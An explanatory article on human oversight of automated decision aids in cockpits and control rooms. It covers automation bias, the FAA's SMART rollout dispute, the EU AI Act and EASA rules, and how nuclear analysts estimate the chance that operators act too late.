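# Human oversight of automated decision aids in cockpits and control rooms under time pressure and uncertainty

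## The people, the tasks and the decision aids

Human oversight of automation means that a person is responsible for monitoring an automated system, can recognise a problem, and can intervene in time to reduce the harm. An autopilot flies the aircraft, whereas a conflict probe only warns an air traffic controller that two flights will pass too close to each other, and the controller decides what to do. The conflict probe is a decision aid, a system that presents, interprets or recommends while a person remains responsible for the decision. Psychologists have worried about how to divide work between people and machines since at least 1951, when a report on air navigation and traffic control by Paul Fitts and colleagues listed what each does better. Much of the difficulty since then has come from limits on the person's time and knowledge.

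### Who decides what, and how fast

An airliner has two pilots. One flies, and the other monitors the instruments and usually handles the radio. The captain is in command whichever of them has the controls. Their fastest decisions take seconds. During take-off, the crew can stop on the runway only below a speed they calculate beforehand. Above it they have to continue, so if an engine fails just short of that speed, they have only a moment to choose. Pilots must respond to a collision-avoidance alarm in about five seconds, but choosing another airport because of fog can take ten minutes of discussion with the airline's dispatcher.

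The controller on the ground keeps aircraft apart within one block of airspace, called a sector. At cruising altitudes in the United States, that generally means five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. The controller has minutes to notice a developing conflict and seconds to issue a heading, altitude or speed. Pilots normally comply, but the captain can refuse an instruction that would endanger the aircraft.

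Traffic managers have a separate job from controllers, though outsiders often confuse the two. They keep demand within what runways, sectors and staff can handle by holding departures on the ground, spacing out arrivals or sending flights around a line of storms. They make decisions for the next few hours and do not talk to aircraft. In the US, some work at individual control facilities and others at a national command center in Warrenton, Virginia.

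In a nuclear power plant, the protection system automatically shuts the reactor down within seconds if a critical measurement crosses its limit. The crew then has minutes to hours to work out what has failed, whether water is still reaching the core, and which emergency procedure applies. Operators work the panels, a supervisor directs them through the procedure, and a shift manager has overall charge of the plant.

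Power-grid operators also work with fast automatic protection. When a line fails, its load shifts at once onto other lines, and relays react in fractions of a second. The operator then has minutes to ask generators for more or less output or, if that fails, to cut off customers. For the most critical limits, North American reliability rules allow at most 30 minutes. A chemical-plant operator, who answers to a shift supervisor, may watch a temperature drift for an hour before having to choose between correcting it and shutting the unit down. Because an unnecessary shutdown is expensive, the operator has a reason to wait, but waiting leaves less time to act.

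Much of this work is supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for automation that controls the process directly, and monitors that automation. Pilots in cruise and plant operators work this way. Air traffic controllers and traffic managers mostly do not, because their software gives advice that they or their colleagues must act on before it affects any aircraft.

### One traffic conflict, four functions

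Automation can take over one part of a task without changing the next, so "How automated is it?" is a poor question to ask about any of these workplaces. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function a little, a lot or not at all.

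Suppose two airliners are at the same altitude on tracks that cross at right angles. Each is 40 nautical miles from the crossing point and flies at 480 knots, or eight nautical miles a minute. They will reach the crossing point together in five minutes, and will breach the five-mile minimum separation roughly half a minute earlier.

Acquiring information here means collecting radar returns, position reports and flight plans and displaying them on a screen. Machines do nearly all of it. To analyse the information, software projects the tracks of two aircraft forward and highlights the pair if the gap between them will shrink below five miles. Controllers did this by eye for decades and still can, but with twenty aircraft on the screen the software may find the pair sooner.

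Then somebody has to decide what to do. One aircraft could climb 1,000 feet, or one could turn behind the other. An aid might list every workable option, show a short list, or propose only the climb. To carry out the decision, the controller tells the pilot to climb, the pilot reads the instruction back and sets the new altitude, and the autopilot flies the climb. A more automated design could send the instruction by data link as soon as the controller accepts it, or without the controller's approval.

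The three authors used a ten-step scale for the choice of action. At the bottom, the computer offers no help. Around the middle, it suggests one option. At the next step it carries out that option if the person approves, and one step further up it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At the top, it decides and acts regardless of the person. The veto step shows why time matters so much. The person formally keeps a say, but having ten seconds to veto is of little use to someone who needs thirty seconds to understand the proposal.

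The authors were fairly comfortable with extensive automation of the first two functions, if it is reliable, but more cautious about automating the choice itself where a mistake would have serious consequences. That advice is sensible, but the later functions depend on the earlier ones. If nobody has entered a change to one aircraft's route, the software will correctly analyse the wrong track and may recommend a climb into a third aircraft's path. The controller still makes the decision, but using information that is already wrong.

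### What monitoring does to the person

The picture in the controller's head is called situation awareness. Mica Endsley's 1995 definition, the usual one, has three layers: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. A controller who sees both aircraft but has not noticed that they are converging has only the first layer. A controller who knows they are converging but wrongly expects one of them to start descending in time has failed at the third.

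People who control a process by hand build this picture as they go, because every action gives them some information. People who have been monitoring automation instead get less of that information, so they are slower to detect a fault and worse at taking over, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem.

Automation bias means using an aid's output in place of one's own checking, and it can occur even in someone who is wide awake and busy. It produces two kinds of error. A controller makes an omission error when they miss a conflict because the conflict probe did not flag it, and a commission error when they accept a recommended climb without looking for a third aircraft. Experiments have measured both kinds, and the results depend heavily on the task and the time pressure.

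Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process operators, described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), and designers have not solved it. She argued that designers regard operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator therefore gets the hardest cases, with less practice for them because the machine handles the routine ones. Manual skill fades with disuse, and so does knowledge of how the process behaves, which people develop by applying it and seeing what happens.

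She noted that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive in the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called to an automated plant by an alarm does not get that time.

Bainbridge also argued that if a computer has the job because it can weigh more information, faster, than a person can, then a person cannot check its decisions in real time by redoing them. The operator can only judge whether the output looks acceptable. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. For many functions, such as inserting a reactor's control rods, a machine that very seldom fails is plainly safer overall than a well-practised human, but her point about the remaining failures still holds.

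### Three kinds of uncertainty

Operators under time pressure are often uncertain, but about different things, and what helps with one may do nothing for another.

Operators can be uncertain about what is happening now. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the crew did not know that a relief valve had stuck open and was draining coolant. A light on the panel showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. A direct measurement of the valve's position would have shown that it was still open.

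Pilots and operators can also be unsure whether the aid is correct. On 14 August 2003 the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working, and the control-room staff did not realise it for more than an hour. The US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) counted this among the causes of a blackout that affected about 50 million people. The operators needed to know that the absence of alarms was no evidence that the grid was normal, and more measurements of the grid would not have helped much with that.

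Operators can also be uncertain about what will happen next, even when they have a perfect picture of the current situation and the aid is working. For example, a controller may not know whether a pilot will begin a climb promptly, or whether a storm will close a route at four o'clock or at six. The remedy is to leave margin or have a second plan.

Displays tend to blur the distinction between the last two. When a forecast gives a 70% chance that storms will close a route, the number describes the coming weather. It doesn't show how reliable the forecast is, that is, whether storms close the route on about seven out of ten such occasions. To judge that, the operator needs the aid's track record, preferably in conditions like today's.

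### SMART, and the argument over who checks it

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using a new decision aid for traffic managers on 21 September 2026. SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) comes from a Boston company, Air Space Intelligence, under a 12-year contract worth about $875 million. According to the FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, airlines and the agency often plan from different data and on different timelines, and clashes between their plans may surface only when flights are at the gate, taxiing or airborne. SMART addresses this by combining some 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict where demand will exceed capacity, and by recommending changes to routes and schedules.

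The "conflicts" that officials talk about here are clashes between plans, not pairs of aircraft five minutes from a crossing point. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* described a tool for planning hours, days and even weeks ahead to cut delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. Shepardson's *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool in DC-area* reported that the first planned use was rescheduling flights cancelled by bad weather. Davis's *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* explained that the software relies on predictive machine learning, not the generative kind behind chatbots.

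Pope (2026) reports in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers* that specialists at a SMART center in Washington review the data and send a recommendation to the command center in Warrenton. The command center passes it to the facilities responsible for the airspace, where local managers decide whether to act on it. In terms of the four functions, SMART does most of the acquiring and analysing, contributes to the selecting by proposing an action, and carries nothing out.

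Phillip Buckendorf, the company's chief executive, stresses this. "The machine never makes a decision," he said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, adding that the tool is for traffic managers and that controllers will still keep aircraft separated. The FAA said much the same in its launch statement, quoted in MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*, that staff review all recommendations and local leadership can accept or decline them.

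As a statement about decision authority, meaning the right to make the choice that takes effect, this fits the route that Pope describes. Having that authority does not ensure that the people along the route can tell a bad recommendation from a good one. Nobody will recompute a forecast from 200 data streams, so the monitoring problem that Bainbridge described applies here too. A manager can ask whether a reroute makes sense given the weather and the staffing on shift, and planning hours ahead should leave time to ask. But with three groups handling each recommendation, each could assume that another has checked it.

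Objections to SMART began on launch day, when Representative Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National Airport, called for its immediate suspension. He said he had learned that controllers had neither helped design it nor received training, as Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'* reported. The controllers' union said in WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) that it had no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART, and so could not judge the effect on its members.

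More than two dozen lawmakers then asked for a pause in a letter of 9 October (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They had seen no safety evaluation or test reports, and several sources had told them that frontline staff heard of the rollout days beforehand or not at all. They raised automation bias by name and asked how SMART performs in severe weather, with degraded data or in an outage. They also asked how much weight staff should give its recommendations, whether a controller or traffic specialist can override one after local leadership has accepted it, and whether anyone records the override. Days later, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, the congressional auditor, to investigate. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*, they also objected to starting in congested Washington airspace instead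 of somewhere simpler.

Some of this criticism is misplaced. The October letter refers to life-or-death decisions, but SMART does not separate aircraft. The auditors' request warns that the tool might "hallucinate", a word that suits chatbots better than forecasting software, which can be wrong without hallucinating. FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* noted that a conversation with the FAA's administrator partly reassured Beyer, though he still signed the letter. The worry about controllers has some basis, because a reroute moves traffic from one sector to another, so a bad forecast could add to a controller's workload. The questions about training and testing are valid whether or not the other criticisms hold.

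Davis reported that, according to officials, phased testing, staff training and assessments took place before SMART spread beyond Washington. The lawmakers had understood that a 90-day evaluation would come first. The FAA announced the expansion to all 22 en route centers, which handle traffic between airports, on 10 November, 50 days after the launch. The agency said SMART had by then helped to reroute 180 flights, and that each had on average taken 10 minutes less and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day. The savings also cover only the reroutes that went ahead, and a manager deciding how far to trust the next recommendation would want to know how many earlier ones colleagues had rejected, and why. Pope observed that the announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about safety testing and training.

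Three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure stopped departures nationwide for nearly five hours. AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* reports that the FAA has ruled out SMART as a contributor because it does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. On 24 November, two dozen House Democrats wrote again, this time about what they called a "largely untested system". They asked for the validation data and the backup arrangements for an outage by 30 November, and cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised concerns. The FAA declined to comment and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool nationally*.

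## What counts as human oversight

Watching a system and stepping in when it goes wrong counts as human oversight only if an organisation has given somebody that job. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set this condition in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, using a definition developed at a 2025 seminar spanning computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. On their account oversight must be deliberate, so an off-duty controller who happens to spot a software fault was not overseeing the software. They also judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, however attentively someone watches.

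A person can operate a system and oversee it in the same minute. A controller is operating when turning one aircraft away from another, and overseeing the conflict probe when comparing the track it predicted with the one the aircraft is actually flying. Gaube and colleagues therefore treat "user" and "overseer" as roles that one person may combine. Combining them creates a problem that Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call role conflict. Because controllers want to keep traffic moving, they may be reluctant to reject a recommendation that would do so.

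Approving a system's outputs counts as oversight only if the person approving them can judge them. In an appendix on air traffic control, Gaube and colleagues write that every decision to accept or override a recommendation is an oversight activity. This seems too broad, even by their own definition, which requires monitoring and some basis for deciding when to step in. A controller who clicks "accept" with no way to judge the recommendation adds a step to the process but doesn't make it safer.

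Being blamed for an accident does not make someone an overseer. An inquiry may fault an operator for failing to stop something that nobody in that position could have stopped. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. Sterz and colleagues hold that people are morally responsible for a risk only if they had the power to affect it, knew enough about it and were in control of their own actions. They point out that legal responsibility can follow different rules, so a controller may be liable for something he or she had no real chance to prevent.

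### Ten seconds to judge an alert

Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access (knowing enough about the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. Suppose a controller gets an alert that two airliners are converging, with a recommendation to turn one of them right. The controller has ten seconds to accept, change or reject the recommendation before it is too late to turn.

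Causal power means being able to make a relevant difference. The controller has a radio and the authority to use it, which is usually enough. But another pilot may be talking on the frequency, or the onboard collision-avoidance system may already have issued a command to climb or descend, which the crews must follow even against the controller's instruction. An override is then what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", like a stop button that isn't connected to anything. They distinguish this from an option that is merely unattractive. Breaking off an approach uses extra fuel and is unpopular, but it works, so a controller who can order it has causal power.

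Having only ten seconds is a bigger problem for epistemic access. The overseer needs only enough knowledge to recognise the risk and pick an action that reduces it. A controller who has been following both aircraft for several minutes may already know this and need the ten seconds only to check the turn against a third aircraft nearby. A controller who was busy elsewhere in the sector has to find the pair, work out where each is going and then assess the recommendation, and so can't oversee the software in that time, even with the same alert and screen.

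Some remedies for poor judgement take time. People who see a machine's answer first tend to notice the evidence that agrees with it, so Sterz and colleagues mention designs that make them think about the case before they see the output. That could work for a traffic manager planning tomorrow's reroutes, but a controller with ten seconds to decide would use most of that time on the exercise.

Self-control means being able to choose an action and carry it through. Fatigue can take it away, and so can a job so dull that nobody could stay attentive, but having to act quickly does not by itself. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who slams the stop button when a factory robot is about to injure a worker. They count this as a real decision, though they concede that others might call it a reflex. The example doesn't transfer well to air traffic control. Stopping the robot is right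 whatever has gone wrong with it, but a controller cannot stop an aircraft in mid-air, and a quick turn in the wrong direction may be worse than no turn.

Of the conditions for oversight, time pressure affects fitting intentions least. The controller presumably wants to prevent a collision, but management can weaken that intention long before the alert sounds. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after each override may hold back when they would struggle to justify it. A controller with ten seconds to act on a bad feeling would struggle to justify an override.

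The four conditions are useful for identifying where oversight fails, but less useful for judging how much of each is enough. Words such as "sufficient" are deliberately vague, because overseeing a hiring tool requires different things from overseeing a factory robot. In a control room, the answer depends largely on whether the situation leaves the person enough time, which can be estimated.

### Oversight by people who are not in the room

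The framework of Gaube, Langer, Tim Miller and colleagues covers many more people than the controller at the screen. They separate a task layer, which contains the work, the AI system, its users and their organisation, from an oversight layer, which contains the people who monitor the task layer, with their own tools and rules. The oversight layer needs at least three parts. Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs before they cause harm, systemic oversight looks for patterns across many outputs and changes the system or how people use it, and compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts.

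In the air traffic control appendix, controllers and their supervisors carry out real-time oversight. They can accept a recommendation, modify it, override it, check it with a pilot or colleague, switch off a faulty function or call technical support. When they have only ten seconds, several of these options are unavailable because they take too long, including the call to technical support. Experienced controllers, safety engineers and developers carry out systemic oversight by studying which recommendations controllers accepted or rejected and tracing why a prediction was wrong. Compliance staff audit the organisation and can suspend a system.

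When the lawmakers asked whether anyone records overrides of SMART, the FAA's planning tool, they were in effect asking about systemic oversight. One manager's decision to decline a reroute protects that day's traffic. A record of several hundred such decisions could show that the tool does badly in, say, fast-moving thunderstorms, but someone has to keep that record and have the authority to act on it.

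Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three aims of oversight, which they rank from easiest to hardest. In handover, a person takes over because the system has failed or reached the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person must notice bad outputs from a system that appears to be working. In synergy, the person must reject the bad outputs and keep the good ones, so that person and machine together do better than either would alone.

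That order makes sense for judgement, but time pressure can reverse it. In a handover, the system may signal its own failure, so the person doesn't have to detect it, but they must then take over the whole job immediately, possibly with skills that have faded. Declining one bad reroute is much easier. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, also worries that an AI system at the limits of its operating conditions may stop giving answers, or give a made-up one without alerting the user. If the answer is made up, the crew gets no handover signal and has to detect the error itself.

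According to the appendix, situations in which nobody can oversee the system are "almost unheard of" in air traffic control. Its example is equipment becoming unusable, and many organisations keep a basic backup for this so that all aircraft can land as soon as possible. Overseeing the controllers themselves is harder at such times, and different procedures apply. When safety staff learn from workload studies or incident investigations that oversight isn't feasible under certain conditions, they are supposed to have controllers restrict operations, ask developers for a redesign and inform regulators, who may change the certification requirements.

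Those steps are sensible, but Gaube and colleagues give no figures to support "almost unheard of", and they wrote the appendix to illustrate a template. An outage is also easier to recognise, because everyone can see that the equipment is down. The controller with ten seconds to decide has working equipment, full authority and a recommendation on the screen, so an auditor using a checklist could easily pass that arrangement.

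### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the company that provides such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the overseers to:

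- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

Article 26 then requires the organisation using the system to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

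Sterz and colleagues examined the text approved by the European Parliament and found that these duties match most of their conditions. The powers to override and stop correspond to causal power and self-control, and the duties about understanding correspond to epistemic access. Intentions have little direct counterpart because the law deals with conduct. They criticise the list as a loose collection that combines a concrete stop button with a vague duty to understand limitations. They also object that it covers a system's output but never mentions its input. This omission is serious in a control room, where a conflict probe may be using an outdated flight plan.

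Article 14 also sets no minimum time for the human to make a decision. A provider could supply a clear display, a training course and an override button, and still leave the controller ten seconds for a thirty-second judgement. A court might decide that this falls short of the article's overall standard of "effective" oversight, but the question will stay open until a case arises or technical standards fill in the detail. Using the stop button to switch off a conflict probe leaves the controller with the same aircraft and less help, so a "safe state" has to include a manual method that the staff still know how to use.

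Whether a control-room system counts as high-risk depends on the industry and on what the system does. The EU AI Act as adopted in 2024 lists AI used as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component performs a safety function or would endanger people or property if it failed. An aid that shows a grid operator which line to relieve before it overloads would probably qualify, but a tool that only finds the cheapest generation schedule probably would not. Chemical plants are not on the list, though AI built into some of their equipment may fall under the Act through product-safety law. The Act also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do preparatory work.

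None of these duties binds a control room yet. The European Commission had expected most high-risk rules to start on 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, but an amending law known as the Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the rules will now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as electricity supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety law covers.

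### Aviation's separate route

Air traffic control is missing from the list because aviation has its own safety law. Article 108 of the AI Act amends that law so that whoever writes new aviation rules on AI safety components must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. This gives rule-writers more discretion than if they had to apply those requirements. Airlines and air traffic services will therefore meet the oversight duty as the aviation rules define it.

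The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is drafting those rules. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) describes four levels of AI, based on how the system and its user share the work. At Level 0, the AI gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. At Level 1, it assists a person, as a conflict probe does. At Level 2, it takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. An official of a Spanish flight school, quoted by Halldale, says Level 3 is divided further into systems that people can still override and systems that they cannot.

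EASA opened the rulemaking on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes general specifications for trustworthy AI across aviation. The notice is meant to prepare for "AI-based assistance and AI-human teaming", as quoted in AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). EASA told Halldale that the framework classifies systems by their level of authority, with their effect on safety as an additional criterion. It also said that explainability and human-centred design should let operators understand a system's limits and intervene safely. The proposal limits how critical an AI system's function may be, at least initially, and bars safety-related systems from continuing to learn in service.

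In its 2026 paper, EASA says the human role must be "clear and workable" and cover training, responsibility, alerting and recovery as well as override. The agency warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. The controller with ten seconds would be a good test case. The paper's advice is for regulators, however, and a manufacturer doesn't have to comply with it.

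EASA will need a second notice to connect the general specifications to existing aviation law. Its terms of reference for the project list the rules it expects to amend, including those on aircrew, controller licensing, air traffic management and aerodromes. EASA planned the second notice for 2026 but did not include it in the recent work it listed for the September conference. The agency says it is already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular design where the ordinary rules don't fit.

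Those concept papers are guidance. Issue 2 (EASA, March 2024) covers Levels 1 and 2. On 3 June 2026 the agency released a proposed Issue 03, which extends the guidance to Level 3, with comments due by 12 August. The EASA announcement refers to operations in which the human user may be remote or absent. A remote user can still oversee the system in real time if the data link allows it and there is enough time. If nobody is present, oversight has to come from the people who set the system's limits and review its record.

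The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-making authority, and cautioned against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. This position is hard to reconcile with Level 2. The pilots' concern is reasonable for systems whose workings nobody can inspect, but formal sole authority would not help a crew that has no time to use it.

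### The American regulators

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), which is a plan rather than a regulation, starts from existing aviation safety rules. EASA talks of human-AI teaming, whereas the FAA warns against treating AI as a person and wants responsibility to stay with people. The roadmap favours introducing AI step by step, and distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use.

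An older FAA rule, section 1302 of the airworthiness standards for large airliners, deals more directly with time. It requires cockpit controls and information to be usable in a way that fits the urgency of the crew's tasks. The equipment must also behave predictably and let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. Applied strictly, the rule would prohibit an override that no crew could use in time. It doesn't cover ground tools such as SMART, which the FAA itself buys, runs and oversees through different offices.

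The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published an AI strategic plan in 2023 with a scale of autonomy much like EASA's. The scale runs from machines that offer insight, to machines that make decisions under human supervision, to machines that act without human intervention. The NRC and the Canadian and British nuclear regulators considered a system's autonomy together with the consequences of its failure in their 2024 paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. Neither document is binding. However, federal rules have long required a licensed operator at the controls of a running reactor, whatever software is in use. This requirement ensures that a trained person is present, but not that this person can judge the software's advice.

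### When the override comes too late

Critics of oversight rules argue that a right to override is meaningless if the person has no time to use it, and that it may also do harm. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. The organisation can point to a human in charge, and may then feel less need to fix the system.

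A short override window protects only against errors that the operator can recognise in the time available. An air traffic controller may need thirty seconds to see that a recommended turn creates a second conflict, but only two to see that it points an aircraft at a mountain. A short window therefore still protects against gross errors, and designers can test which errors operators recognise in time.

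Defenders of oversight reply that people can exercise it beforehand. Sterz and colleagues count adjusting a system's parameters as oversight, and Gaube and colleagues suggest guardrails before deployment where real-time oversight may be infeasible, though they are discussing systems of many interacting AI programs. For the controller, this could mean an earlier alert, a limit on the number of aircraft in the sector while the aid is running, or a ban on using it in storms. Pilots already calculate their take-off decision speed in advance in the same way, because nobody could work it out when an engine fails.

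Setting limits on an automated aid in advance counts as human oversight only if someone keeps monitoring how those limits perform in service and can change them. An engineer who sets an alert threshold and then moves on to another project has helped design the aid but is not overseeing it. Even with continued monitoring, limits protect best against failures that somebody foresaw, and the controller will still face the others in real time.

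Cockpit collision avoidance shows how pilots can follow a computer's instructions without checking its reasoning while people still oversee the system. Pilots have about five seconds to respond, so they train to follow the instruction unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and other people oversee the logic. One spoken instruction used to be "adjust vertical speed, adjust", which meant that the crew should climb or descend less steeply. Safety specialists, who had months to study recorded encounters, found that some crews had done the opposite, a problem no pilot could have diagnosed in five seconds. The next version of the software replaced the instruction with "level off".

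## Time available and time required

A controller who needs thirty seconds to judge a recommendation but has only ten cannot oversee it. Few real cases are this clear, because both times vary. The same controller might need eight seconds on a quiet morning and forty in a storm, and the ten seconds available might turn out to be fifteen. Nuclear engineers have dealt with this problem for decades because they have to decide which emergencies they can leave to the operators. They estimate the probability that a crew will run out of time, and the same calculation shows whether a decision aid raises or lowers that probability.

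### From the first cue to the last useful moment

In 2022 the NRC published IDHEAS-ECA, a method for estimating how likely operators are to fail at a particular task. The analyst first draws a timeline that begins with the event, such as an emergency shutdown of the reactor. Some time may pass before any instrument gives the operators a cue. The time available runs from that cue until action can no longer help.

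In that interval the crew must detect the cue, interpret it, decide what to do and do it. The action can include walking to a valve, fetching tools and putting on protective clothing, and a decision takes longer if a colleague has to approve it. The NRC also counts the time the plant takes to respond. Operators may need only minutes to start cooling a reactor, but reaching the target temperature takes much longer because there are limits on how fast they may cool it. An analyst who counted only the time until the cooldown began would badly underestimate the time required.

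The analyst can instead subtract the wait from the time available, which makes the deadline the last moment when someone can start to act and still succeed. Both methods give the same answer if the analyst counts the wait only once. For example, suppose two airliners will lose their five-mile separation in four and a half minutes. If the pilot needs 15 seconds to read back an instruction and start climbing, and the aircraft needs a minute to gain 1,000 feet, the controller must give the instruction within three and a quarter minutes.

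A conflict probe that flags a conflict between two aircraft a minute sooner adds a minute to the time available. An aid that shows what has gone wrong shortens the diagnosis, which is part of the time required. Neither shortens the physical response, such as an aircraft's climb or a plant crew's walk to a valve. If the crew spend most of their time walking, a quicker diagnosis saves them little.

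### The probability of being late

Both times vary. Some crews are slower than others, and a large leak empties a tank sooner than a small one. Analysts therefore describe each time with a probability distribution and calculate

P(late) = P(time required > time available).

To do this, they take each possible deadline, find the share of responses that would miss it, and average those shares according to how likely each deadline is. If both times follow normal (bell-shaped) curves and are independent of each other, the result is

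P(late) = 1 − Φ[(μₐ − μᵣ) / √(σₐ² + σᵣ²)].

Here μₐ and μᵣ are the mean times available and required, σₐ and σᵣ are their standard deviations, and Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below the value in brackets. The numerator is the average time margin and the denominator is how much that margin varies, so a ten-minute margin may be ample for one task but thin for another. For convenience, the formula assumes that the two times are independent, but a large leak can both shorten the time available and set off more alarms, which slow the crew down. In that case the formula gives too low a probability.

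The choice of curve can greatly change the estimated share of late responses. In the NRC's worked example, half of crews finish within 20 minutes and 95% within 24. The time available has a median of 30 minutes and a 95th percentile of 35. If both times follow lognormal curves, which have a long tail on the slow side, 0.29% of responses are late. If the time available instead follows a Weibull curve, which here gives more weight to early deadlines, 2.5% are late. With a fixed 30 minutes available, 0.013% are late. The highest estimate is nearly 200 times the lowest, although the typical crew and the typical deadline are practically the same in all three cases.

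The NRC warns that treating the time available as fixed underestimates the probability of responding too late. Even so, according to Suh (2021), analysts use a single best estimate of that time when they study accidents up to the point of core damage. NRC staff also used a fixed time in a confined-space scenario, where they compared a range of response times with 60 seconds.

The NRC recommends modeling the time required with a lognormal curve because that curve best fit recorded completion times. Most crews finish near the median time, and a few take far longer. Analysts who have only a single typical time can assume that the 95th percentile is about 1.6 times the median. That ratio comes from work inside nuclear control rooms, and the NRC cautions that it may be too optimistic for work elsewhere in the plant.

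### An aid that is sometimes wrong

Suppose a crew have exactly 20 minutes to diagnose and correct a fault. The numbers are invented, and the times required are assumed to be normally distributed.

| Condition | Mean time required | Standard deviation | Late responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 12 min | 4 min | 2.3% |
| Aid gives the correct diagnosis | 9 min | 4 min | 0.3% |
| Aid gives a wrong diagnosis | 18 min | 5 min | 34% |

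A wrong diagnosis is worse than none because the crew pursue it, notice that the readings don't fit, and have to start again. If the aid is wrong in a fraction q of events, the share of late responses is 34.5% × q + 0.3% × (1 − q). This is lower than the 2.3% without an aid only if q is less than about 5.8%. With an aid that is right 94 times out of 100, this crew would therefore be late slightly more often than with no aid.

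The 5.8% threshold applies to emergencies. An aid could be right on 99% of ordinary days and still do much worse in the rare events when the crew need it. The threshold also depends on the deadline, and a mediocre aid can look good when people would often fail without it. If the crew had 14 minutes instead of 20, they would be late 31% of the time without the aid, and the aid would reduce lateness as long as it was wrong in fewer than about 30% of events.

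This calculation counts a crew as successful if it acts in time, even if it does the wrong thing. A crew that accepts a wrong diagnosis at once and acts on it in six minutes is therefore a success. Suppose that the aid is wrong in 3% of events, and that the table's 34% applies only to crews who resist the wrong advice. If nearly half of the crews follow that advice, the extra failures cancel the aid's whole benefit, even if unaided crews never make the same mistake.

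IDHEAS-ECA analysts deal with this by separately estimating P(error), the probability that a crew will fail for reasons other than lateness, such as misreading an instrument. They then combine it with P(late), the probability that the crew will be too late, as 1 − (1 − P(error)) × (1 − P(late)). More time does not always reduce P(error). *Reliability or ethics* (Söffker and Shyshova, 2025) reports an experiment in which people identified objects in road traffic. They were wrong 20% of the time with a five-second limit, 15% with six or eight seconds, and 38% with ten. The last figure is odd, and I would not rely on it without a repeat of the experiment.

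### How nuclear analysts apply the comparison

SPAR-H, an older NRC method, replaces the curves with five levels of available time. The analyst starts from a failure probability of 1 in 100 for diagnosis and 1 in 1,000 for a simple action, then multiplies each by factors for conditions such as stress, training and available time. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) explains the time levels in terms of the margin (time available minus time required). The multipliers below are for diagnosis while the reactor is at power.

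| Level | Time margin | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | Negative | Failure is certain |
| Barely adequate | Zero | 10 |
| Nominal | Small | 1 |
| Extra | Less than the time required | 0.1 |
| Expansive | More than the time required | 0.01 |

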